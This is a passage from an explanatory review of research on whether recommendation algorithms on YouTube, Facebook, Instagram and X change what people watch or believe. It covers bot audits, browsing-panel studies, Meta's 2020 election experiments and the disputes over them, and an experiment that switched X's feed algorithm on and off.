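Hosseinmardi and colleagues took the choices from real people instead. They used a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From the 4,583 panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they extracted nearly 25,000 stretches of 120 consecutive videos and chose 125 of them for the main experiment. They call these "focal users", although some stretches came from the same person. Thirty-two of the histories were centrist, and the other 93 contained substantial far-right viewing. Such far-right histories made up only about 1 percent of the full sample, but the researchers deliberately included many because critics worry about heavy consumers.

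For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. Then they diverged:

- The control bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- The up-next bot always played the top video in the sidebar.
- The random-sidebar bot picked at random from the first 30 sidebar videos.
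- The random-homepage bot picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers repeated this two or three times for most histories because YouTube's recommendations differ somewhat even between identical accounts. Some later audits also compare accounts with the same history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), for example, describes a test of TikTok's feedback controls that used accounts cloned from a single initial run.

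Each video received the partisan score of its channel. Scores averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.08, and higher scores were further right. Anything above 0.16 counted as far right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues then defined a user's preference as a subtraction:

preference = partisan score of the control bot's videos − partisan score of the rule-following bot's videos

If the real person's next videos average +0.20 and the up-next bot's average +0.08, the preference is 0.12. A positive number means the real person watched more right-wing material than a bot that relied on recommendations.

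For centrist histories, the four bots ended up with similar diets. The gap grew with the amount of far-right viewing, and for the heaviest far-right viewers the recommendations were much more moderate than what the person went on to watch. The team found similar results for people who mostly watched far-left channels. A regression gave these estimates for the right-leaning sample:

| Rule the bot followed | Estimated preference | 95% confidence interval | In SD units |
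|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.027 to 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.019 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.045 to 0.050 | 0.59 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues take the positive numbers as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. However, these numbers are regression intercepts, not average gaps. The regression also accounts for how many of the first 60 videos were center, right and far-right, so each intercept is the predicted gap for someone who had watched no videos from those categories among the first 60. The experiment had no focal users like that.

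Predicting the gap for a more realistic viewer requires adding the other coefficients back in. For the up-next bot, each far-right video in the first 60 adds 0.003 to the gap and each center video subtracts 0.001. Someone who watched 40 far-right and 20 center videos would have a predicted gap of 0.029 + 0.120 − 0.020 = 0.129, or about 1.6 SD. For someone who watched 60 center videos, the predicted gap is 0.029 − 0.060 = −0.031, but the published coefficients are so heavily rounded that the true prediction could be about zero. For the random-sidebar bot, the coefficient on center videos is positive, which doesn't fit the team's statement that more centrist viewing shrinks the gap. The evidence for moderation is therefore strong for heavy partisans and weak for centrists, who account for about two-thirds of the histories.

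The team used the same data to study bursts, in which a user watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier work had found that bursts predict more partisan viewing later, possibly because YouTube overreacts to them. Among users who had watched two to four far-right videos in the last six before the split, the gap between control and rule-following bots widened. The real users went on to watch more far-right material than the recommendations alone would have supplied, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts signal a change in the user's tastes.

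Another experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewing history, then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, a period the team calls the recommender's "forgetting time", the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Starting with 120 videos from the far-right history instead of 30 slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

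The forgetting result is good evidence against the claim that YouTube keeps recommending videos that match people's old interests after they have moved on, at least in the sidebar. But the bots changed what they watched all at once and never went back. A person trying to stop would still see some far-right videos on the homepage and might click on one. The team tested subscriptions only in the four-bot experiment, where the heaviest far-right accounts also subscribed to their three most-visited channels, so how fast recommendations change for a subscriber who loses interest remains untested.

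### Does the gap measure preference?

The control bot replays the videos a real person watched. YouTube had suggested some of them through its homepage, sidebar or autoplay, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the person's tastes. The control bot's viewing therefore already reflects both the person's preferences and the algorithm's influence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticize earlier research for not showing what people would have watched without recommendations, but their own design doesn't show it either.

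Three conditions matter here, and the experiment covers two of them. In this example the scores are invented.

| Condition | Average partisan score |
|---|---|
| The person chooses, with recommendations available | +0.20 (control bot) |
| A script follows the recommendations | +0.08 (rule-following bot) |
| The person chooses, with no recommendations | unobserved |

The measured preference is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. If the missing number is +0.20, the recommender had no effect on this person. If it is +0.10, the recommender doubled the partisanship of their viewing, even though someone who only followed its recommendations would have watched less partisan videos.

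Suppose YouTube's homepage shows 15 videos and one of them is far right. A bot that picks homepage videos at random picks it one time in 15, while a person who likes such videos picks it every time. All the far-right videos this person watches come from YouTube's recommendations, but a study that subtracts the bot's far-right viewing from the person's would attribute the difference to preference. That is reasonable only if the person would otherwise have found the same videos by searching.

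The experiment measures the effect of replacing a person's own picks with automatic acceptance of recommendations. Bots that began with real far-right histories saw less extreme videos when they followed recommendations than when they followed the person's own picks, and the gap did not change over the 60 videos. This result runs against a popular version of the rabbit-hole story, in which someone who lets YouTube run drifts to the extremes.

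Scoring videos by channel has the same weakness as scoring news by website. If YouTube tended to recommend the most extreme videos from moderate channels, the experiment would not detect this. About 20 percent of the videos had no score. The team left them out of the main results but repeated the analysis with the missing scores filled in. Haroon and colleagues avoided the channel problem by scoring individual videos, but their scores depend on who shares each video on Twitter.

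Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge the channel-level scoring and several other limits. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations and reported that watch time for "borderline content and harmful misinformation" fell by 50 to 70 percent. Earlier claims about radicalization may have been accurate for the earlier system, but nobody outside YouTube can restore that system to check. The panel covered only desktop viewing. The bots ran in early 2023 on histories from 2021 and 2022, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

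The researchers conclude that since 2019 people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations "play, if anything, a moderating role". The moderating role is well supported when the comparison is with automatic acceptance. The claim about preferences is stronger, and it depends on the unobserved row of the table. The title of the Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, is a stronger claim still. Radicalization is a change in beliefs, but the experiment measured which videos bots played, and the bots had no beliefs.

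### How real viewers reach extreme channels

Viewing records can't show what people would have watched without recommendations, but they can show how people arrived at an extreme video. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension logged their visits and saved copies of the YouTube pages, including the recommendations, so the team could compare the recommendations participants saw with the ones they followed.

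The team used lists drawn up by scholars and subject experts to classify channels as mainstream media, alternative or extremist. Over the study, 15.4 percent of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel and 6.1 percent watched at least one from an extremist channel. But 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6 percent accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist ones. That 0.6 percent is about seven people, so findings about the heaviest viewers of extremist channels rest on very few individuals.

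These viewers tended to have hostile views already. A 2018 survey measured hostile sexism among 851 of the participants on a scale from 1 to 5. The team's model predicts less than half a minute a week on alternative channels for people at the bottom of the scale and 383 minutes for those at the top. The margin of error on the upper figure is wide, from about 76 to more than 1,900 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing on its own, but not after the team adjusted for sexism.

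People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85 percent. About half of visits to these videos came from outside YouTube (52 percent for alternative channels and 47 percent for extremist ones), compared with 42 percent for mainstream media videos. Links on other social media sites were an especially important source of these visits. Fringe sites such as Gab and 4chan are small, but a visit to one preceded 9 percent of extremist-channel views.

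YouTube's recommendations still followed the viewer's current interest. When a participant was watching an alternative video, 48 percent of the recommendations on the page led to other alternative videos. For extremist videos, the figure was 41 percent. Recommendations of either kind were very rare on mainstream news and other pages, which made up 96 percent of views. Haroon and colleagues found a similar pattern with scripted accounts, which were recommended partisan videos after watching partisan videos. Chen and colleagues add that few people have such viewing habits.

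They then counted rabbit holes, using four conditions that each narrow the one before.

| Condition, added in sequence | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The recommendation led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
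| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By this definition rabbit holes were rare, and only 1 percent of participants fell into one that ended at an extremist channel. Low rates can still involve many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's American audience at more than 250 million. If the sample resembled that audience, 3 percent would be about 7.5 million people over a few months.

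The last two conditions exclude people who already subscribed, on the reasoning that they had chosen this content. But someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and then subscribed would look in the 2020 data like someone who had chosen it independently. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments with human viewers, makes the same objection to subscription data. Chen and colleagues agree, calling their figures a lower bound and making no causal claims. They also note that YouTube might have increased some participants' resentment before the 2018 survey measured it.

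The visits from outside YouTube are ambiguous too. Someone who follows a link from Facebook or Twitter didn't need YouTube's recommender to find the video, but another company's ranking system may have shown them the link.

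## Meta's 2020 election experiments

Scripted accounts have no opinions, so the YouTube audits could not show whether recommendations change anyone's politics. An experiment that could show this needs real users, random assignment and control over the feed. In 2020 Meta let outside academics run such experiments on Facebook and Instagram users around the US presidential election. The analysis of 208 million users by González-Bailón and colleagues came from the same project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study.

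*Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary on one of the project's later papers, gives two reasons for working with the company: people drawn to fringe content gather in tight clusters that observers easily miss, and only the platform can run a randomized experiment inside itself. Levy randomized what Facebook users saw by offering them subscriptions, which didn't require Meta's help, but changing how the Facebook app ordered posts did.

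### Who designed and controlled the work

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and, as Iyer reports, chose 15 more researchers. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), they could choose only people who had already worked with Meta through Social Science One, an earlier collaboration with academics. Meta also had to approve every experimental design.

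Meta paid for the research, and the academics accepted no money from the company. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, describes the division of work. Meta and NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, collected the data. Meta's staff wrote the code that prepared the platform's records, the outside researchers reviewed it, and both sides analyzed the results. The lead academic authors had the final say over the text and the analysis plan, which they registered publicly in advance. Meta could not block a paper because of its findings.

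The academics never held individual users' raw records. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor and the project's independent observer, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that the academics checked code and watched over shared screens while Meta's researchers ran it.

Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. On Facebook, 14.6 million people saw the invitation and 193,880 (1.3 percent) agreed to take part. The feed experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December. Participants answered two surveys before the experiments and up to three during them. They knew Meta might change their feeds, but not how.

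### Three months without ranking

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of these users to a chronological feed and left a control group with the usual algorithm. A news story, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), reported around 40,000 volunteers across Facebook and Instagram.

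People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. Secondhand accounts often get the size of the drop in time wrong. The news story says the chronological group spent about half as much time as the control group, and Iyer's primer says 73 percent less. But in Iyer's account of a companion experiment, 73 percent is how much more time the control group spent on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The volunteers were therefore unusually heavy users, which affects how far the results apply to other people.

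Participants spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Iyer reports that their time on TikTok rose by 36 percent and their time on YouTube by 20 percent, and both apps use recommendation algorithms. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing ranking from one app, including whatever people did instead, rather than the effect of removing algorithms from their lives.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The next table compares it with two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. A source is a friend, Page or Group. It is like-minded if Facebook's software estimates that its politics match the user's, and cross-cutting if they are on the opposite side. The first three columns come from Iyer's summary, and the last comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not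 polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023).

| Share of what participants saw on Facebook | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | No reshares | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |

Participants saw about 2.6 times as much from like-minded sources as from cross-cutting ones under both the usual ranking and the chronological feed. Ranking increased the shares of both, at the expense of moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Most of the tilt toward like-minded sources therefore came from the friends, Pages and Groups that participants already had, as it did for liberals in the 2015 count by Bakshy and colleagues. As in that study, Facebook had suggested some of those friends, Pages and Groups, so they were not entirely the users' own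 choices.

The chronological feed also contained more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from sources Meta had designated untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half.

Guess and colleagues predicted that the chronological feed would reduce disagreement on issues and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. They also expected it to reduce political knowledge and participation. The surveys showed no significant change in polarization, knowledge or other key attitudes, and no difference in turnout. The only form of participation that fell was activity on the platforms.

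### Reshares, like-minded sources and advertisements

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a companion paper in *Science*, tested resharing, which critics blame for viral outrage. For three months the treatment group saw no reshared posts in their feeds. Iyer reports that the share of the feed from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from Groups rose by 8 points and from Pages by 2. The treatment group saw less political news and less news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less often on links from highly partisan outlets. They also spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook than the control group (64 percent more than the average user, compared with 73 percent more for the control group).

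Removing reshares did not measurably change polarization either, but participants without them knew less about recent events. This result comes from the unweighted sample, not from the estimates weighted to represent Facebook's users. Reshares carried accurate news as well as rumors, so participants without them saw less of both.

The like-minded experiment tested the echo chamber idea more directly. Nyhan and colleagues first measured how common echo chambers were among US adults on Facebook. For the median user, 50.4 percent of the content they saw came from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Politics made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 percent.

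For a random half of 23,377 participants, the researchers ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed, including nonpolitical ones. They moved these posts down as far as they could without nearly emptying some people's feeds. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The treatment group saw 255, and the number from like-minded sources was about a third lower, at 92. Sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting filled more of the gap than cross-cutting sources did.

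The treatment group, whose feeds showed fewer posts from like-minded sources and more from cross-cutting ones, engaged less with like-minded sources in total and more with cross-cutting ones. But they were more likely than the control group to engage with any given like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with any given cross-cutting one. Nyhan and colleagues take this as evidence that algorithms cannot fully counteract people's preference for congenial material. The choice of posts shown could also have produced this pattern, even if users' preferences played no part. The like-minded posts that still appeared after being pushed down were probably those with the highest predicted engagement, and the extra cross-cutting posts probably came from lower in the ranking.

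The eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, did not change detectably. Seven of the eight estimates lay within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of the candidates fitted their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with a range from 0.001 to 0.111. It suggested slightly more partisan consistency among people who saw less from their own side, but was not significant after the researchers adjusted for running many tests. None of the 272 tests on subgroups, divided by traits such as ideology, digital literacy and earlier exposure to like-minded content, was significant after the same adjustment.

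The advertising experiment, published in March 2026, dealt with a different kind of selection. Campaigns choose whom to advertise to, and in 2020 they mostly chose their own supporters. A survey would have found that people who saw many Trump advertisements liked Trump, even if the advertisements had no effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) instead replaced political advertisements with non-political ones for randomly chosen users during the six weeks before the election. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and about three-quarters completed the final survey. Another group on Facebook lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as uploaded lists of supporters.

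The Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, participation or turnout. For all of these except turnout, the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements were requests for money and only about a quarter were meant to persuade, which helps explain why opinions did not change.

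The result for votes is less conclusive than "no detectable effect" suggests. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing all the advertisements on Facebook instead of none gave the viewer's own party 0.020 net votes per person, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.042. At the top of that range, the advertisements would have shifted a party's margin among its own supporters by about four votes per hundred people. Much of that would cancel out nationally because both parties were advertising, and the team calls the overall political impact minimal at best. The advertisements could still have been worth the money to each campaign, because the data do not rule out a return of 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with about six in an earlier study of television.

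### What the null results rule out

The feed experiments estimate the effect of changing the feed for three months during a presidential campaign. The people whose feeds changed already used Facebook or Instagram and had agreed to take part, while nearly everyone else kept the usual ranking. Each of these conditions limits what the null results mean.

Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more in either direction on all eight main measures. On a 100-point warmth scale, that would be 2.4 points if ratings had an SD of 20, as in the earlier example. The experiment was more sensitive for affective polarization, with a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD. This is the smallest true effect that a design of this size would usually detect.

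Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.12 SD equals nearly six years of growth and 0.019 SD just under one year. The experiments therefore rule out that a feed transforms its users' politics within a single campaign, or that reordering it would quickly undo decades of growing hostility.

The experiments provide much less evidence about slow effects. Ranking cannot have caused all of the yearly growth, which began long before Facebook existed. But even if it had, its share over three months would be about 0.005 SD, roughly a quarter of the smallest effect the like-minded experiment could reliably detect. If removing the ranking reversed the trend at the same pace, the surveys would still not have detected the change. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the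 cumulative effects of years on Facebook. They found no sign that the results differed by how long people had used the site, which is some evidence against a large accumulated effect, but everyone in the sample was already a user. Carry-over from before the experiment, for instance through accounts people already followed, could also hide an effect.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not increase it. They note that increasing it might raise polarization more than reducing it lowers polarization, so finding no effect from a reduction does not show that an increase would have no effect. Wagner says researchers are probably least likely to see polarization fall during an election. Ideally, Wagner told Hendrix, the experiments would have started almost two years before the vote, with some participants treated early and others late.

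The experiments also miss any effect that ranking has on what politicians and publishers write. If ranking encourages angry posts, participants in both groups still see them, only in a different order, so comparing the groups does not measure this effect, however large it is. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of the platform now called X, points out this gap in the work of Guess and colleagues. According to Iyer's summary, Guess and colleagues raise a related problem themselves, which is that participants saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked.

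*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) turns this into a general objection, arguing that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person reaches independently but are poorly suited to outcomes that emerge from how people interact, such as the polarization of a whole society. The objection is sound, but the trials are still informative. If ranking polarized people mainly by changing what each of them read, removing it for individuals should have reduced their polarization at least somewhat. The null results suggest that this direct effect is weak over a few months. The case that ranking matters therefore has to rest more on slow effects, or on ranking's influence over what politicians, publishers and other users post.

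Finally, the volunteers in the like-minded experiment used Facebook more than its users in general and saw more like-minded content. About half had a college degree, and 54 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers weighted the attitude results to match eligible Facebook users on measured traits, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences between the 1.3 percent of people who accepted the invitation and those who did not.

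### The emergency changes

Meta also changed the ordinary feed while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out 63 temporary changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Guess and colleagues did not mention these changes, although the ordinary feed was their control condition.

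The criticism mainly concerns one result. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. (This is the same gap as the rise of more than two-thirds, but calculated relative to the chronological feed.) A reader could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

To test this, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta that counts how often users saw links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand news sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24 percent lower than before. They concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the 40.9 percent.

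A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have widened the gap between the two feeds. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is about 59. If the measures lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22 percent instead of the published 41. If they worked only from 3 November, a little over half of the experiment, the share would have been about 68 and the gap 32 percent. On either assumption, Facebook's usual ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy material than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the published one.

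The true starting date probably lies between those two cases. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists changes to the feed algorithm on 29 September and on four days in October 2020, citing a timeline of interventions that González-Bailón and colleagues published later. The first change came five days after the experiment began.

Bagchi and colleagues' 24 percent estimate is weaker evidence than the result they challenge, because it compares one period with another without a control group, and the news changed a great deal after election day. They say that a surge in election misinformation might have affected their estimate. They also counted links to low-rated websites, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with repeated violations. The emergency measures could have affected the chronological group too, because that group's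 friends were resharing what they found in their own ranked feeds.

Random assignment protects the original comparison from much of this. Both groups lived through the same election and the same weeks, so the difference between them correctly measures the effect of replacing the feed Facebook was then running with a chronological one. But the same switch in an ordinary year might have a different effect. Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system could have led to different results, but that warning is of limited use to readers who do not know that the ranking had changed.

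*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the paper's conclusions than a letter alone would give. In December 2024, the journal also published a formal correction to the paper by Guess (2024).

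A newer experiment from the project makes it less likely that the emergency measures also explain the null results on attitudes. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report cutting participants' exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70 percent on both platforms. This cut was much larger than the disputed 24 percent, yet it had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material. Such sources made up only 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, according to University of Technology Sydney. However, the experiment took place during the same election, so the emergency measures had probably already removed some of the material whose effects it was testing.

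### Independence by permission

The dispute also shows how much the academics depended on Meta, which supplied the data, paid the costs and could change the control condition without announcing it. Meta's statement released with the first papers, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), described the outside researchers as having had full operational and intellectual independence.

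Wagner observed about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and had access to drafts, emails and governing documents. In the resulting commentary in *Science*, Wagner calls the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concludes that the project is not a model for future collaborations because it was "independence by permission from Meta".

Wagner told Hendrix in an interview that Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics could only test changes like removing a feature or reverting to chronological order. Meta did not let them invent new interventions, such as a redesigned feed that might reduce polarization. So the project could test whether removing something from Facebook helped, but not whether a better algorithm would have.

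Access to information was also uneven. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer other information. In one case, academics working on a *Science* paper asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that Meta had refused. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using a form of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

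Meta's researchers also influenced the order of publication. They expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those first. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner says one could read this as an attempt to make the absence of large effects the headline. But experiments are quicker to analyze than the project's larger descriptive studies, and the academics agreed to the order. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented them as further evidence that the platforms' key features alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought Clegg had claimed more than the findings supported.

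González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly rejected another group's claim that recent platform research gave industry partners control over how variables were coded. The *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. These positions are partly compatible, because the lead academics decided how to analyze the data but relied on Facebook's software to identify liberal users and on the company's records to identify sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

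The project declared its ties to Meta. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the social media research in top journals has ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties go undisclosed. Papers with such ties are also less likely to examine the effects of platform-scale features. This association could arise because companies choose agreeable researchers, because researchers avoid awkward questions, or because platforms share data only on some topics.

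Outside researchers cannot settle these disputes by repeating the experiments, because only Meta can change its feeds in this way. Bagchi and colleagues warn that some of the 2020 results might not replicate, since they may reflect the temporary changes. Even if Meta agreed to repeat the experiments, they would test a different algorithm.

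## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Outside researchers can run feed experiments on X because the app lets users choose between two tabs. The "Following" tab shows posts in chronological order. The "For you" tab uses an algorithm to reorder posts from followed accounts and add posts from accounts the user does not follow. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on one tab or the other, without X's cooperation, and reported the results in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

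Meta's experiment with a chronological feed found no effect on political attitudes. Philine Widmer, a researcher on the X experiment, told PsyPost (2026) that such work had only tested switching the algorithm off for people who might have used it for years. Lasting influence from those years could have hidden an effect. The X experiment also tested switching the algorithm on.

### Two experiments in one

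The polling company YouGov recruited participants who said they used X at least several times a month. In a first survey in July, 76 percent said they used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. A random draw then gave everyone an equal chance of being assigned either feed for about seven weeks. Participants received two reminders during that time and earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the final survey.

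Because random assignment ignored which feed people started on, the study contains two experiments. Of the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, about half stayed on it and half moved to the chronological one. The difference in outcomes between those halves is the effect of switching the algorithm off. The other 1,206 people began on the chronological feed and were split into groups of 626 and 580, and the difference between those groups is the effect of switching it on. Pooling everyone would have averaged the two effects instead of measuring each one.

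The team asked about party loyalty and warmth toward each party before and after the seven weeks. It asked about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine only at the end. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and 2,387 let the team collect the list of accounts they followed.

### What moved and what did not

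The main measure combines all the questions about policy and current events into one index, where higher values are more conservative. Switching the algorithm on raised the index by 0.124 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21, P = 0.004), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching it off also raised the index, but only by 0.017 SD, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.453).

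The raw figures for the four groups show where the difference lies.

| Feed before, then during the experiment | Chronological, chronological | Chronological, algorithmic | Algorithmic, algorithmic | Algorithmic, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
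| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The 4.7-point rise in the first row, from 37.8 to 42.5, is a change in an average score. Each person scores 0, one third, two thirds or 1, depending on how many issues such as inflation, immigration and crime they put among their priorities. The rise therefore does not mean that 4.7 percent of users became Republicans.

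In every row, people who used the algorithmic feed at some point look broadly alike, and those who stayed on the chronological feed differ from them, as we would expect if the algorithmic feed had a lasting effect. But only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomized. Comparing the first column with the third, for instance, means comparing people who chose different feeds.

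Party loyalty and affective polarization did not move in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues combine them into one measure, on which switching the algorithm on had an effect of −0.004 SD (P = 0.824). The implied margin of error is roughly 0.04 SD, so the null result is precise. Over seven weeks, the experiment changed people's views on particular issues but not their feelings about the parties. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that a different intervention on X did shift those feelings.

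Unlike for the party questions, there are no answers to the policy questions from before the experiment, so nobody can check whether the groups of 626 and 580 already differed in their views on Ukraine or Trump. The P values account for chance differences between the groups, and the team adjusted for party and demographic traits, but a before-and-after comparison would have been stronger.

### Could switching off be the mirror image?

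The two effects could be the same size even though only one was statistically significant, because the second experiment may have failed to detect its effect. If opinions depended only on the current feed setting, switching the algorithm off would lower the index by as much as switching it on raised it, an effect of −0.124 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues test for this symmetry in their supplementary material. The rough check here uses the estimates in their main text and is not their own result. The switching-off estimate of 0.017, with a P value of 0.453, implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.023. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, far from the −0.124 that a full reversal would produce. At most, the interval allows a reversal of about a fifth of the switching-on effect.

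The switching-on estimate is uncertain too, with a standard error of about 0.043, so a fairer test adds the two estimates. If the effects were equal and opposite, the sum would be close to zero. The actual sum is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, with a standard error of √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049. That is 2.9 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a thousand.

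For engagement, by contrast, the effects of switching the algorithm on and off are compatible with being equal and opposite. Switching on raised the team's engagement measure by 0.140 SD, and switching off lowered it by 0.055 SD. By the same calculation, these changes sum to 0.085 SD, with a standard error of about 0.065. How much people use X may therefore depend on the current setting, while their opinions do not revert within seven weeks. The calculation does not explain the asymmetry.

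### From recommended posts to followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after it is switched off. This is a form of carry-over, and they have some evidence for each step.

To see what the algorithm promotes, the researchers used the extension to record more than 268,000 posts from each kind of feed and the language model Llama 3 to label them by political leaning and type of account.

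| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The biggest change is that the algorithmic feed shows less than half as many posts from news organizations as the chronological feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an earlier independent study of the same two feeds, also found that the choice of timeline changed the news people saw but had less effect on their attitudes. The algorithmic feed favors popular posts too, averaging 13,212 likes per post, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

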